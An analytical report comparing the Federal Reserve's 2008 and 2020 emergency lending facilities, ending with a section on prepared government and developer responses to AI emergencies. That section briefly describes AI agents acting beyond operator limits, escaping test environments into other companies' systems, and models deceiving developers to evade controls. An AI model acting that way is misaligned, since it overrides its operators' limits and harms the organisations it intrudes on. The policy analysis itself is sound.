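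Buying corporate bonds was much less familiar. The New York Fed's *Policy Actions in Response to the COVID-19 Pandemic* (2022) calls the two corporate facilities the Federal Reserve's first intervention in that market. The secondary market facility, which bought existing debt from investors, began on 12 May with exchange-traded funds (investment funds whose shares trade on a stock exchange). It didn't buy individual bonds until 16 June, 85 days after the announcement. The primary market facility, which could buy new debt directly from companies, opened on 29 June, but no company used it. The Fed seems to have started with what was easiest to trade, which let it enter the market five weeks before it began buying individual bonds.

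The Main Street Lending Program was for businesses too small to sell bonds. A bank made a loan on standard terms and sold 95 percent of it to the programme, so the Federal Reserve had to write terms that suited both banks and a wide range of companies. According to the New York Fed's articles, this was the Fed's most direct involvement in business lending since the 1930s and 1940s. The programme supported $17.5 billion of loans to more than 2,400 borrowers. The table counts 88 days from the detailed announcement on 9 April, but businesses waited 105 days from 23 March, when the Fed said it planned such a programme. A separate version for nonprofit organisations opened on 4 September.

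The Municipal Liquidity Facility opened 47 days after the Fed announced it. It offered three-year loans to states, large cities and counties, and some other public bodies. It lent to only two borrowers, the State of Illinois and New York's Metropolitan Transportation Authority.

These comparisons have a weakness, because the Federal Reserve didn't choose at random which facilities to revive. The 2008 facilities it reused were mostly for short-term markets, where a delay of a few days can force a sound company to default. Officials would have had good reason to work on those markets first even if they had no earlier facilities to copy.

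### The TALF as a test case

The TALF had a 2008 model but was complicated to run, so its speed shows the effect of having a model separately from the effect of simple operations. In 2020, an investor buying $10 million of securities backed by small business loans, for example, might have to put up $1 million and could borrow the other $9 million from the TALF for three years. The loan was nonrecourse, so if the securities became worthless, the investor lost the $1 million and the TALF bore the rest of the loss. The Federal Reserve therefore had to decide carefully which securities to accept and how much to lend against each kind.

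In October 2008 the Federal Reserve and the Treasury began looking for a way to revive the market for asset-backed securities, which had almost shut down. Staff at the Board of Governors wanted to finance new investment funds in partnership with the Treasury and private investors. New York Fed staff wanted to lend directly to investors, and their model was adopted. The Fed announced the facility on 25 November and opened it four months later. *The Term Asset-Backed Securities Loan Facility* (Caviness, Sarkar and colleagues, 2022) puts the delay at five months, but the dates in Logan and colleagues' account give exactly four.

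Much of the delay came from rules written without such a facility in mind. Primary dealers could not act as the New York Fed's agents until the Securities and Exchange Commission exempted them from a ban on arranging credit. Closed-end investment funds also needed an exemption from a rule on who holds their assets. Hedge funds would not take part until the Fed lifted limits on executive pay for companies receiving emergency loans. Staff also had to make sure the credit ratings were sound at a time when similar ratings had failed badly elsewhere.

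Staff considered a faster design, with broad rules on eligible securities and a large haircut on all of them. But this would have given investors a reason to bring the worst securities that qualified, so the Federal Reserve checked the securities in more detail instead. *Crisis Liquidity Facilities When Arbitrageurs Are Constrained* (2022), a Chicago Fed working paper, finds, however, that rejecting some collateral reduced participation by investors who were short of capital.

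The TALF's borrowers were another source of delay. The TALF was unusual among crisis facilities because it lent to many kinds of nonbank financial firms (Meisenzahl and Pence 2022, *Crisis Liquidity Facilities with Nonbank Counterparties*). The first version made more than 2,000 loans to nearly 200 borrowers, most of which had no existing arrangement for borrowing from a Reserve Bank.

Officials did not have to choose between rival designs again in 2020. The Federal Reserve announced the new TALF 17 days after the fund run began, whereas it had announced the original 71 days after Lehman failed. It made commercial mortgage securities and securities backed by corporate loans eligible on 9 April and published its first answers to investors' questions on 12 May. It took the first loan requests on 17 June, 86 days after the announcement, which was 34 days fewer than the original took to open.

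Caviness and colleagues say this gap was long because the new version was more complex. It accepted more kinds of securities, each with its own market conventions. It also took requests for all of them twice a month, while the old TALF had held one monthly round for commercial mortgage securities and another for everything else. Because of this extra work, the gap may understate how much time the model saved. Staff may also have felt less pressure to open quickly, since the market had largely recovered by June. Investors requested only $252 million in the first round and about $5 billion across all twelve rounds.

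The secondary market corporate facility had no 2008 precedent, yet it made its first purchases 36 days before the revived TALF took its first loan request. Reusing an earlier facility can settle the main design, but staff still have to write the contracts, check the assets and sign up the borrowers.

### Swap lines and the British response

The Federal Reserve's dollar swap lines are an example of a crisis tool that stayed open between crises. Under a swap line, the Fed gives a foreign central bank dollars in exchange for its currency, and the foreign central bank lends the dollars to its own banks. The Fed set up the first two lines of the 2008 crisis in December 2007, with the European Central Bank and the Swiss National Bank. By 29 October 2008, more than ten months later, it had lines with 14 central banks.

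Five of those lines became permanent in 2013. On 15 March 2020 the Federal Reserve and its partners cut the price of dollars from the five lines and offered 84-day loans as well as one-week loans, starting that week. Four days later the Fed restored temporary lines with the other nine central banks. Central banks had restored in less than a week a network that originally took more than ten months to build. The lines did better than any of the revived lending facilities, probably because central banks had kept the contracts in force and the procedures in use.

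The Fed also created a facility on 31 March 2020 that let foreign central banks borrow dollars against their Treasury securities. It opened six days later, on 6 April. Like the Paycheck Protection facility, it was new but relied on familiar assets and existing relationships.

The Bank of England has also bought commercial paper in two crises. The British government announced the first scheme on 19 January 2009, and the Bank made its first purchases 25 days later, on 13 February. The Bank and the Treasury announced the Covid Corporate Financing Facility on 17 March 2020, the same day as the CPFF announcement, and it opened six days later, on 23 March.

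The British case supports the claim about experience better than the CPFF does, because the second British scheme opened much faster than the first. It also suggests that the New York Fed could have opened the CPFF in less than four weeks. The Bank of England used a separate company too, so the need to set one up cannot fully explain the CPFF's delay. But the British scheme and the CPFF had different legal settings and dealt with companies differently, and one British comparison is not enough to establish how much of the 19 days saved was due to experience.

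The British government had no earlier scheme of this kind for wages. It had rehearsed an influenza pandemic in 2016, but in July 2020 the House of Commons Public Accounts Committee criticised it for failing to plan for the economic effects of one. The Treasury had to design its main support schemes in March 2020 as businesses were closing. On 20 March it announced the furlough scheme, which paid most of the wages of employees who had no work. Employers could apply from 20 April, 31 days later.

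A month is quick for a new national scheme, and about as long as the New York Fed needed to reopen the CPFF. Employers already sent the tax authority payroll data each time they paid their staff, so the authority could check claims against its own records. The scheme worked less well for people missing from those records, such as some who had recently changed jobs. An economic plan might have identified these gaps in advance, but the payroll system probably sped up the scheme more than a written plan would have.

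### Other reasons for the speed

The pandemic hit many markets at once, so officials had a reason to announce several facilities together. In 2008, they could treat the dealers' trouble in March and the money funds' trouble in September as separate problems. The breadth of the 2020 shock may explain much of the difference between 205 days in 2008 and 37 hours in 2020, but it doesn't explain how officials had full terms ready for the CPFF on the first day.

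In 2008, officials often did not know what the collateral was worth. When TALF staff studied older private mortgage securities, they concluded that protecting the government might require a haircut of up to 100 percent, which would have meant lending nothing. In March 2020, the commercial paper and most of the dealers' collateral were easier to trust. This should have shortened both stages, but the facilities took longer to open.

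In 2020 the Treasury offered $10 billion for the CPFF at the start, which resolved the question that had delayed the 2008 version most. Without that money, drafters using the 2008 term sheet would have had to reopen the question or keep the surcharge. The Treasury Secretary could also have blocked all of the facilities.

Political support for a rescue was stronger in 2020 than in 2008. Many people blamed financial firms for the 2008 crisis, while few blamed companies or dealers for the pandemic. The House of Representatives rejected the first rescue bill in September 2008, whereas the Senate passed the CARES Act 96–0. But the Federal Reserve announced the three revived facilities more than a week before the CARES Act became law, so support in Congress can explain the later programmes better than the early ones.

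Emergency loans add to the reserves that banks hold at the Federal Reserve, and in early 2008 extra reserves tended to push short-term interest rates below the Fed's target. Officials therefore limited the size of some programmes and designed others to avoid creating reserves, for example by lending dealers Treasury securities instead of cash. In October 2008 Congress let the Fed start paying interest on reserves, which gave it another way to control rates. By 2020 officials no longer had to limit emergency lending to keep rates on target.

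Some of these explanations overlap with the experience gained in 2008. Logan and colleagues write that officials in 2008 approved programmes only once runs were clearly doing serious damage, and that earlier and broader action might have worked better. Officials in 2020 could draw on that lesson and point out that the earlier facilities had not lost money. Both would have helped them even without the contracts and term sheets from 2008.

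### Does experience speed the response?

Boyarchenko and colleagues argue that reviving a facility was much easier than building one from scratch. They stress operational readiness, but their main evidence is how quickly the Federal Reserve announced the facilities. They do not compare how long facilities took to open in the two crises, and for the CPFF that comparison would have weakened their argument.

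Reusing the 2008 designs helped the Federal Reserve respond faster in 2020. It announced the CPFF in half the time it had taken in 2008, and the TALF in about a quarter of the time. Officials had spent weeks in 2008 working out how each facility should operate, and in 2020 they could reuse those decisions. The Treasury's money and the breadth of the shock also helped, so experience explains only part of the difference.

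The case that the 2008 model saved time is weaker for opening a facility. The CPFF took longer to open in 2020 than in 2008, but it might have taken longer still without a model. The closest new facilities, for municipal debt and existing corporate debt, took 47 and 50 days to open, compared with the CPFF's 28. This suggests that the model saved about three weeks, but the estimate is very rough, since commercial paper is more standardised than either kind of debt and officials had more reason to hurry with the CPFF.

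The Federal Reserve's experience in 2008 did not help it recognise the money fund run sooner in 2020. In 2008 a large fund announced losses the day after Lehman failed, which made the danger obvious. In 2020 there was no such event, and officials tried their ordinary tools first. They had the AMLF's terms throughout those 12 days, but they still had to judge when to use them.

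## What did the quick relaunch achieve, and what did the 2008 model miss?

Short-term funding markets began to recover within days of the March 2020 announcements, and the revived facilities probably contributed. The best evidence is that the funds, dealers and securities best placed to benefit from a facility recovered faster than the others. But the 2008 facilities did not fix the disorder in the Treasury market, and they offered little to most companies and local governments. One reform adopted after the 2008 run also seems to have made the 2020 run worse.

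### Commercial paper spreads

The market for the shortest loans recovered first. On 17 March, when the Federal Reserve announced the CPFF, top-rated non-financial companies were paying 117 basis points over the OIS rate to borrow for a week. By 14 April, when the facility made its first purchase, they were paying 11, according to Boyarchenko and colleagues. For a company rolling over $100 million, the cost above OIS fell from about $23,000 a week to about $2,000. The spread for top-rated financial firms fell from 46 basis points to 1.

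For top-rated non-financial companies, the spread over OIS on three-month borrowing kept rising for two weeks after the announcement, peaked at 322 basis points on 1 April and was still 125 on 14 April. At the peak, borrowing $100 million for three months cost about $805,000 over OIS. At the CPFF's revised price it would have cost about $375,000, including a registration fee on $100 million, but the facility was not open yet.

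This sequence is hard to explain if the promise of CPFF money caused the recovery. A one-week note sold on 17 March fell due three weeks before the facility opened, while a three-month note fell due in June, when it was open. An investor who counted on the CPFF for repayment should have preferred the longer note. But investors did not know the opening date, and many wanted their cash back quickly whatever the Fed promised. Even so, other measures probably caused much of the early fall in one-week spreads.

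Companies in the second rating tier could not use the CPFF, apart from those downgraded after 17 March, and their spreads recovered more slowly. Their three-month spread had fallen by only 50 basis points by 14 April and did not return to normal until late summer. Credit risk must also explain part of the difference between the tiers, because one-week spreads fell more slowly for top-rated companies in badly hit industries, such as airlines and hotels, than for other top-rated issuers with the same access to the CPFF. Investors were evidently judging how much the pandemic would hurt each borrower.

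### Money funds with more and fewer illiquid assets

So many measures came within two weeks that a simple before-and-after comparison cannot separate the effects of one facility from those of the others. Researchers have therefore compared the funds or securities a facility could support to similar ones it could not.

For the MMLF, Anadu and colleagues compare funds that held different amounts of illiquid assets, such as commercial paper and certificates of deposit. A fund with more of these assets had more to gain from a facility that financed their sale. The researchers took each fund's holdings in December 2019, before the run could change them, and estimated an equation of this form on daily data from January to April 2020:

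*fund's flow today = fund's usual flow + today's flow common to all funds + β × illiquid share, counted only after the MMLF opened*

For institutional funds, β was 0.043, so a fund with 10 percentage points more of its assets in illiquid holdings had daily flows about 0.4 percentage points higher once the facility was open, relative to other funds and to its own earlier pattern. For a $10 billion fund, that is about $40 million a day, or roughly 8 percent of its assets over the first 20 business days.

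One objection to this method is that funds with more illiquid assets may have suffered more in the panic, and so would have recovered more when confidence returned for any reason. Dollar funds based in Europe are a useful check because almost all their investors are institutions, but the funds could not use the MMLF. The share of illiquid assets made no measurable difference to their recovery. It also made no measurable difference among American retail funds, whose outflows had not depended on how liquid a fund was. The European result makes a general recovery a less likely explanation.

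The effect on interest rates is less certain. Rates on second-tier commercial paper, which the MMLF did not accept, fell about 0.9 percentage points less than rates on top-rated paper. Adjusting for second-tier paper's greater sensitivity to market turmoil reduced the difference to between 0.3 and 0.6 points, and for overnight paper it was no longer statistically significant. The CPFF also excluded most second-tier paper, so this comparison can't separate the effects of the two facilities.

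Certificates of deposit allow a cleaner test of the MMLF, since the CPFF did not buy them. The MMLF accepted negotiable certificates but not ordinary deposits that the holder cannot resell. Rates on negotiable certificates fell more than rates on those deposits, by 0.2 percentage points for certificates with up to a week left and 0.1 points for those with 15 to 30 days left. These estimates are smaller than the first one for commercial paper but more convincing.

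None of these estimates measures the value of speed, but the fund flows give some idea of it. Domestic prime funds lost $143 billion between 6 and 26 March, but only $28 billion from 23 March, when the MMLF opened, to the end of the month. So about four-fifths of the money had left before the facility made its first loan. More than half of the $28 billion left in the first two days, before the Boston Fed accepted certificates of deposit. By the end of April the funds had regained $47 billion.

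### Dealers who could borrow

The PDCF was meant to help dealers keep buying when their customers wanted to sell. O'Hara and Zhou (2020), in *Anatomy of a Liquidity Crisis*, found that the average cost of trading corporate bonds had by then nearly tripled to more than 90 basis points. For large trades in investment-grade bonds, it rose from 24 basis points in February to more than 150 on 23 March, so selling $10 million of bonds cost about $150,000 instead of $24,000. Investors could also trade with each other on electronic platforms, but at the worst point this cost more than twice as much as trading with a dealer.

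O'Hara and Zhou used two limits on the PDCF to isolate its effect. Only primary dealers could borrow from it, and the bonds they pledged had to be investment grade. If the loans helped, trading costs should have fallen most for investment-grade bonds that primary dealers handled. In the week after the facility opened, costs on these trades fell by an extra 10 basis points. The Fed announced its corporate bond facilities that week, but those were open to many kinds of sellers, so they are unlikely to explain an advantage for primary dealers. When the researchers looked only at bonds just above and just below the investment-grade cutoff, the estimate was larger but less precise.

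The PDCF's announcement on 17 March had no significant effect of this kind in the two days that followed. The announcement test covers only four days, so it could have missed a small effect, but the facility seems to have worked mainly once dealers could borrow. By contrast, most of the effect of the corporate bond facility for existing debt on trading costs came after the announcement but before the Fed had bought any bonds. Bonds that matured within five years, which the facility could buy, became 9 basis points cheaper to trade relative to longer ones. Dealers are more willing to hold bonds they expect to be able to sell later, but a dealer short of cash needs an actual loan.

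Dealers also help companies to sell new commercial paper, often by buying it themselves and financing it until they find investors. Carlson and Macchiavelli (2021), in *Primary markets for short-term debt and the stabilizing effects of the PDCF*, matched the securities that dealers pledged to the facility with records of new issues in March and April 2020. They found that companies issued more commercial paper on days when dealers pledged it, especially second-tier paper, which the PDCF accepted. They found no such link for the volume of certificates of deposit, but banks paid about 0.3 percentage points less on certificates that dealers pledged, at a time when the average spread was 1.3 points. Both results appeared only for securities that issuers had sold through dealers.

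Carlson and Macchiavelli say they cannot prove causation. The result on volume may arise simply because a dealer that has just bought a large issue has more unsold paper to finance and is more likely to need a loan. In about 96 percent of the observations for top-rated paper, nobody issued the security that day, so the result may partly mean that dealers pledge paper on the day they buy it. The result on price is stronger, because dealers who only wanted to profit from cheap loans would have pledged the certificates with the highest yields, but the ones they pledged had lower yields.

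All these comparisons leave out any benefit that reached both groups. If the PDCF reassured every dealer, for example, its effect was larger than 10 basis points.

### Why low use need not mean failure

The Federal Reserve lent much less through the three facilities in 2020 than in 2008, but the difference varied greatly by facility.

| Facility | Measure | 2008 version | 2020 version |
|---|---|---|---|
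| **CPFF** | Peak holdings | Nearly $350 billion | $4.3 billion |
| **PDCF** | Peak lending | More than $140 billion | More than $35 billion |
| **AMLF / MMLF** | Total assets pledged | About $200 billion | $58 billion |
| **AMLF / MMLF** | Use as a share of fund assets | About 10% | Just under 8% |

The money fund facility was almost as important to its market in 2020 as in 2008, because prime funds had become much smaller. The PDCF's market had shrunk too. Martin and McLaughlin put tri-party borrowing against non-government securities at $600 billion in August 2008 and $340 billion in March 2020. After Bear Stearns nearly failed, dealers borrowed about $40 billion from the first PDCF, a smaller share of that market than in 2020. Their borrowing peaked much higher after Lehman failed.

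Only the CPFF went almost unused. Boyarchenko and colleagues argue that a backstop can succeed without lending much, because investors have less reason to refuse a borrower they know can get cash. Deposit insurance can likewise prevent a bank run without paying anyone. They also point out that banks had more capital than in 2008 and could give companies back-up credit.

A simpler reason for the low use is that private borrowing was already cheaper when the CPFF opened. Top-rated non-financial companies could borrow for three months at 125 basis points over OIS that day. The facility charged 110 basis points plus a one-time fee of 10, which is equivalent to another 40 basis points a year on a single three-month loan. A company that needed only one loan would therefore have paid about 150 at the CPFF. Registering would have made sense mainly as insurance or for repeated borrowing.

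The low figure is consistent with a successful backstop, but also with a facility that arrived after other measures had largely calmed the market. Boyarchenko and colleagues acknowledge that it is hard to know how much the later programmes contributed. The CPFF cost taxpayers nothing. The Treasury got back its full $10 billion with $4.8 million in interest, and the facility made a profit of $49.1 million.

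### The Treasury market

In the autumn of 2008, frightened investors bought Treasury securities. In March 2020 they also wanted safety at first, but then many sold Treasuries to raise cash. The yield on the ten-year note rose from 0.54 percent on 9 March to 1.18 percent on 18 March, although share prices were falling sharply. Foreign central banks, bond funds and hedge funds all sold, and some hedge funds had to because they had bought the securities with borrowed money.

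This was dangerous because other markets depend on Treasuries. Banks and funds hold them as a reserve they can turn into cash at any time, and lenders accept them as the safest collateral. Investors who can't easily sell Treasuries will try to sell something else, or stop lending.

None of the three revived facilities could solve this problem. Suppose a dealer buys $1 billion of Treasuries from a bond fund and finances them with a loan from the New York Fed. The dealer still owns the securities, so under a 5 percent leverage ratio its parent bank must hold $50 million of capital against them. O'Hara and Zhou note that some dealers had reportedly run out of room for more securities. Selling securities to the Fed makes room, which a larger loan cannot do.

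The Federal Reserve therefore bought the securities. Its Treasury holdings grew by $1 trillion in four weeks, according to Money and Banking's *The Fed Goes to War*, an April 2020 commentary. Over the same period, its lending to banks, to primary dealers and in support of money funds grew by only $100 billion.

The Fed already knew how to buy Treasuries. In March 2009 it had announced purchases of up to $300 billion over six months to lower long-term interest rates, and it could proceed slowly. In 2020 it had to buy securities from dealers quickly enough for the market to work again. Officials could learn little from the old programme about how much that would take. On 15 March they committed to buying $700 billion, and eight days later they made the commitment open-ended. The purchases also gave cash to investors who might otherwise have sold commercial paper or left prime funds, which is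 another reason not to credit the revived facilities with the whole recovery.

### Ordinary companies and local governments

Large companies can sell commercial paper or bonds, but small and mid-sized ones depend mainly on bank loans, and the lockdowns were cutting off their revenue just as banks became more cautious. Bordo and Duca (2021), in *An Overview of The Fed's New Credit Policy Tools*, argue that the 2008 tools were inadequate for this reason. Neither a restaurant that had lost its customers nor a manufacturer with a low credit rating could use any of the three revived facilities. Even in 2008 the CPFF was mostly for the financial sector, since non-financial companies accounted for only about a fifth of the commercial paper market.

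State and local governments were in a similar position. Investors were withdrawing money from mutual funds that held municipal bonds, and the funds had to sell the bonds quickly, which lowered prices and made new borrowing more expensive. The MMLF and the CPFF soon accepted some short-term municipal debt, but a city with a budget gap needed money for longer than three months.

The new facilities of 2020 were meant to meet these needs, and the evidence of success is strongest for the corporate bond facilities. From 1970 until the 2008 crisis, medium-grade corporate bonds yielded on average 2 percentage points more than ten-year Treasuries. This gap usually grows when unemployment rises, and it reached 6 points in the 2008 crisis. In 2020 it stopped growing after the Fed announced the bond facilities, although unemployment kept rising. Bordo and Duca estimate that without the facilities, the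 gap would have grown by another 2 to 4 points and output in mid-2021 would have been 1 to 2 percent lower.

That estimate is probably too high. It assumes that bond investors interpreted unemployment in 2020 as they had in earlier recessions, but many of the 2020 layoffs were temporary. Bordo and Duca also cite a narrower study, which found that the 23 March announcement lowered yields on eligible bonds by 0.2 percentage points relative to ineligible ones. That comparison leaves out any benefit shared by the whole market, while the higher estimate may include the effects of other policies.

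Money and Banking raised a political objection to how this gap in the 2008 model was filled. It accepted the revived facilities as part of a central bank's normal work in a crisis, but the CARES Act also made the Fed decide which companies and local governments should get subsidised credit. It argued that elected officials should make those choices, and that the Fed could eventually lose its independence through lobbying over them. Congress could have given the Treasury the task and the money instead. If this argument is right, the narrow scope of the 2008 facilities was partly a sensible limit on the central bank, and Congress and the Treasury were as responsible as the Fed for the lack of preparation.

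### How the 2014 fund rules gave investors a reason to leave

The Securities and Exchange Commission's 2014 rules let a prime fund suspend withdrawals or charge a fee once its weekly liquid assets fell below 30 percent. Below 10 percent, the fund had to charge a 1 percent fee unless its board decided otherwise. The rules were supposed to protect the investors who stayed, but they also meant that every investor knew when a fund might suspend withdrawals.

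The average institutional prime fund had 42 percent of its assets in this liquid form at the end of February 2020. If a $10 billion fund started with that share, or $4.2 billion, and paid departing investors only from that reserve, withdrawals of about $1.7 billion would leave it with $2.5 billion out of $8.3 billion, which is 30 percent. Institutional funds lost 33 percent of their assets in three weeks, so investors had good reason to think about the 30 percent threshold. A fund manager could stay above it by selling longer-term paper instead, but there were very few buyers.

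Federal Reserve officials and economists foresaw this danger, but the Commission wrote the rules. In 2013 Rosengren, the president of the Boston Fed, wrote to the Commission about it on behalf of the Reserve Bank presidents, and a New York Fed paper on "preemptive runs" followed in 2014.

The main evidence that the rules made the run worse is that two research teams found investors left institutional funds faster when the funds had fewer liquid assets. One team measured extra outflows of 1.1 percentage points a day, which would add up to about 11 percent of a fund's assets over ten business days. But these funds were also less able to pay their investors, besides being closer to the threshold, so some investors would have left them first even without the rules.

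The rules probably accelerated withdrawals from institutional funds, but investors would have left in large numbers anyway. Retail investors faced the same limits, yet their withdrawals did not depend on a fund's liquid assets. They were more likely to leave if the company that ran their fund also ran an institutional prime fund, so they may have been copying the larger investors. The 2008 run happened before the rules existed and was proportionally about as large, although it had a more obvious trigger.

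The reform's one clear benefit was that the Fed had a much smaller prime fund industry to rescue in 2020. Prime funds had shrunk by more than $1 trillion between November 2015 and October 2016 as investors moved to government funds.

No fund suspended withdrawals or charged a fee in March 2020. In July 2023 the Commission abolished the power to suspend withdrawals in this way and ended the link between fees and the 30 percent threshold. It also raised the minimum for weekly liquid assets from 30 to 50 percent. Institutional prime funds must now charge a fee when net withdrawals exceed 5 percent of their assets in a day, unless the cost of meeting them is negligible. The fee is meant to make departing investors pay for the sales they cause. An investor who expects heavy withdrawals tomorrow still has some reason to leave today, but a fund can now use its liquid assets without making a suspension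 more likely.

### Does a ready rescue invite risk-taking?

A prime money market fund usually pays more than a government fund, partly because its assets are harder to sell in a crisis. If investors expect the Federal Reserve to support those assets, they can collect the extra yield and leave the public with much of the risk. Fund managers then have less reason to hold cash, and regulators feel less pressure to fix the weakness. Having a template for reissuing the facility may make this moral hazard worse.

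The MMLF's terms give this objection some support. Funds sold their assets at book value, avoiding the losses they would have taken in the market. The MMLF also lacked the AMLF's 2009 requirement that a fund have lost at least 5 percent of its assets in a day or 10 percent within five business days. In practice, the funds that used the MMLF had lost an average of 19 percent of their assets between 6 and 20 March, while the others had gained about 3 percent. Most of the funds using it clearly needed help, but investors may still have chosen prime funds in earlier years because they expected such help.

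The strongest reply extends Potter's argument about rehearsals, which is that everyone already expects the central bank to act in a bad enough crisis. Without the old term sheets, officials would have had to improvise again in 2020, and the rescue would have come later and perhaps on worse terms. Officials who prepare a facility in advance have time to think about its price and conditions, and regulators can limit risk-taking through liquidity and capital rules. The reply is weaker for corporate bonds, because the 2020 rescue was the first in that market and helped create the expectation of others.

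Later research supports that concern. *Whatever It Takes?* (2023), by the economists Valentin Haddad, Alan Moreira and Tyler Muir, estimates that when the Fed announced its corporate bond purchases, investors expected about five times as much price support in a worse scenario as in the middle one. It also finds that such implied promises keep affecting prices and risk afterwards. This is good evidence that investors count on future help, but it does not show how much extra risk companies took because of it.

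The evidence from the commercial paper market is ambiguous. Boyarchenko and colleagues report that between the two crises the market moved towards riskier issuers and longer maturities, as one would expect if investors were relying on a rescue. But the 2008 CPFF bought only top-rated paper, so investors had little reason to expect protection on second-tier paper. Low interest rates, which encourage investors to seek higher yields, may better explain the shift.

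The Federal Reserve had to step in again in March 2023, after Silicon Valley Bank failed. Within two days it announced a new facility that lent to banks against government securities at face value, although many were worth much less. Critics can reasonably see this as another step towards routine rescues, but the banks' losses came mainly from a rapid rise in interest rates, and the case doesn't show that they took the risk because of the help given in 2020.

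The claim that rescues delay reform is also hard to test. Boyarchenko and colleagues expect that the Fed will have to step in again during very large shocks unless the structure of money markets changes. Liang (2020), in *Corporate Bond Market Dysfunction During COVID-19 and Lessons from the Fed's Response*, describes a similar weakness in corporate bonds, where investors' demand for quick cash in a crisis has outgrown what the market can supply. But the Commission took almost six years to adopt its main fund reform after the 2008 run, and a little over three after the 2020 run. A second rescue may have made the need for reform harder to deny, but nobody can know how quickly regulators would have acted if the Fed had let the funds fail.

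## What prepared responses exist for an AI emergency?

An AI emergency is an event in which an AI system causes or is about to cause serious harm and people have hours or days to act. By December 2026, governments and AI developers had definitions, reporting rules and voluntary procedures for such an event, but little that an official could complete and issue the same day, as the Federal Reserve did with its term sheets in March 2020. However, the AI incidents of 2026 suggest that slow detection was a bigger problem than the lack of prepared documents. OpenAI could stop its systems fairly quickly once it knew what was happening, but it sometimes took weeks to find out.

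When the Federal Reserve revived the Commercial Paper Funding Facility (CPFF), it had a trigger, named decision-makers, a legal power and a defined action. Most of the AI measures lack at least one of these.

| Measure | Trigger | Decision-maker | Legal power | Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **US AI Action Plan (2025)** | None | None for an emergency | None | Calls for standards and plans |
| **US National Cyber Incident Response Plan (2016, draft update 2024)** | Severity scale for cyber incidents | Named federal agencies | Each agency's existing powers | Coordinated response |
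| **US incident practices (October 2026)** | Definition of a "control incident" | The developer's leadership | None (voluntary) | Shut down, keep evidence, check before restarting |
| **California's frontier AI law** | Four kinds of safety incident | None for a shutdown | Fines for not reporting | Report within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are at risk |
| **New York's RAISE Act (from 2027)** | Defined safety incidents | None for a shutdown | Fines for not reporting | Report within 72 hours |
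| **EU AI Act** | Serious incident or systemic risk | European Commission | Can restrict or recall a model | Report, reduce the risk or withdraw the model |
| **US–China channel** | "AI incidents", undefined | Not named | None | Communicate |
| **Developers' safety policies** | Mostly dangerous capabilities | The developer's leadership | Control of its own systems | Add safeguards, delay or stop |

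The European Union comes closest to having all four, but its power to recall a model was designed for products already on the market. None of the American measures in the table lets a named official order a developer to stop a system.

### Federal plans in the United States

The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 recommended that the government add AI to its existing incident response procedures. Raunak and Cihon (2026), who work at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), quote the main passage in *AI Incident Management*. It gives NIST the lead. The plan also called for the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) to revise its playbooks for federal networks so that security chiefs would consult AI officials during an incident. Both recommendations concern preparation, and the plan doesn't define an emergency or put anyone in charge of one.

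The most detailed result came 15 months later, on 16 October 2026, when NIST, CISA and the National Security Agency (NSA) published ten voluntary practices in *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training*. "Super intelligence", or SI, is the Trump administration's term for AI. The agencies define an "SI control incident" as one in which an AI agent, a system that carries out tasks on its own, takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that breach the limits set by its operator. An unauthorised payment would count, unless an outsider had tricked the agent into making it, because the agencies treat that as an instructed action.

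National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* lists steps for a developer whose agent leaves its test environment and enters another company's computers. The developer should automatically stop that agent and pause similar ones, cancel any passwords or keys it obtained, and preserve the model and the logs. People should then verify the key facts, and the developer should notify the other company and the government. Before a restart, the developer has to confirm that its monitors and shutdown controls work, test whether the new controls would have caught the incident, and record the risk it is still accepting.

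This is the nearest American equivalent of a template, but each developer still has to fill in the most important parts. The agencies ask for a shutdown policy and a scale for judging severity, yet they list severity scores as future work. A company could follow every practice and still set its shutdown threshold too high.

The practices are also written mainly for organisations that train or test agents. TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, an opinion article by an executive at a security company, argues that this leaves out the organisations that agents break into. The criticism is partly fair, because the practices recommend that developers warn those organisations and share evidence with them, but offer little guidance on how the organisations can detect an intruding agent themselves.

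NIST is still working on broader guidance. More than 400 people attended its workshop on AI incidents in May 2026, and it published a report on the workshop in November, announced in NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026). NIST plans to update its general guide to incident response, possibly with one part on cybersecurity and another on misuse, malfunctions and unintended actions, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*. Workshop participants warned that an agent's failure could unfold faster than people can react. ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps* adds that responders normally isolate an infected computer, but disconnecting one machine may not stop an agent that is using several connected services.

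The government has a more mature plan for cyberattacks. *US's nationwide response plan for 'black' level cyber attack* (Matthews) describes the draft update of the National Cyber Incident Response Plan. The plan's scale runs from level zero, an insignificant event, to level five, an imminent threat to essential infrastructure, government stability or American lives. Under the 2016 policy behind the plan, the FBI leads the investigation and CISA helps the victims protect their systems. Officials could use these arrangements if, for example, an AI agent attacked a power company. The arrangements would be less useful if the agent were still inside its developer's systems and had not yet attacked anyone.

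DiMolfetta (2026) reports in *CISA outlines internal plan to swiftly address cyber, infrastructure threats* that CISA has also given its staff internal guidance on what senior officials need to know about major risks and the agency's ability to respond. The guidance could speed up decisions, though it covers infrastructure threats in general.

### Duties to report an incident

The NIST workshop presentation *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) distinguishes the formal notice a company sends to an authority from the work of responding to the incident. Most of the new law covers only the notice.

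California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in effect since January 2026, requires developers of the most advanced models to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. The definition covers loss of control over a model, but only if it causes death or injury. It also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. An AI agent that steals data from another company might therefore not count.

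From January 2027, New York's RAISE Act will require safety incidents to be reported within 72 hours. That is a much shorter deadline than California's usual one, but neither law authorizes the office that receives the reports to shut down a model.

In the European Union, developers of the most capable general-purpose models must report serious incidents "without undue delay". The EU's voluntary code of practice, which OpenAI has signed, gives developers two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure and five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach involving their model.

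Since August 2026 the European Commission has also been able to enforce the rules for these models. It can ask a developer to reduce a systemic risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, and it can fine a developer that refuses. It may hold a "structured dialogue" with the developer first. A recall would not, however, affect an unreleased model. The EU's separate reporting duties for high-risk AI systems, such as some used in hiring or health care, do not apply until December 2027.

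In all three jurisdictions the deadline starts when the company discovers or establishes what happened, so a strict deadline does little about an incident the company hasn't noticed.

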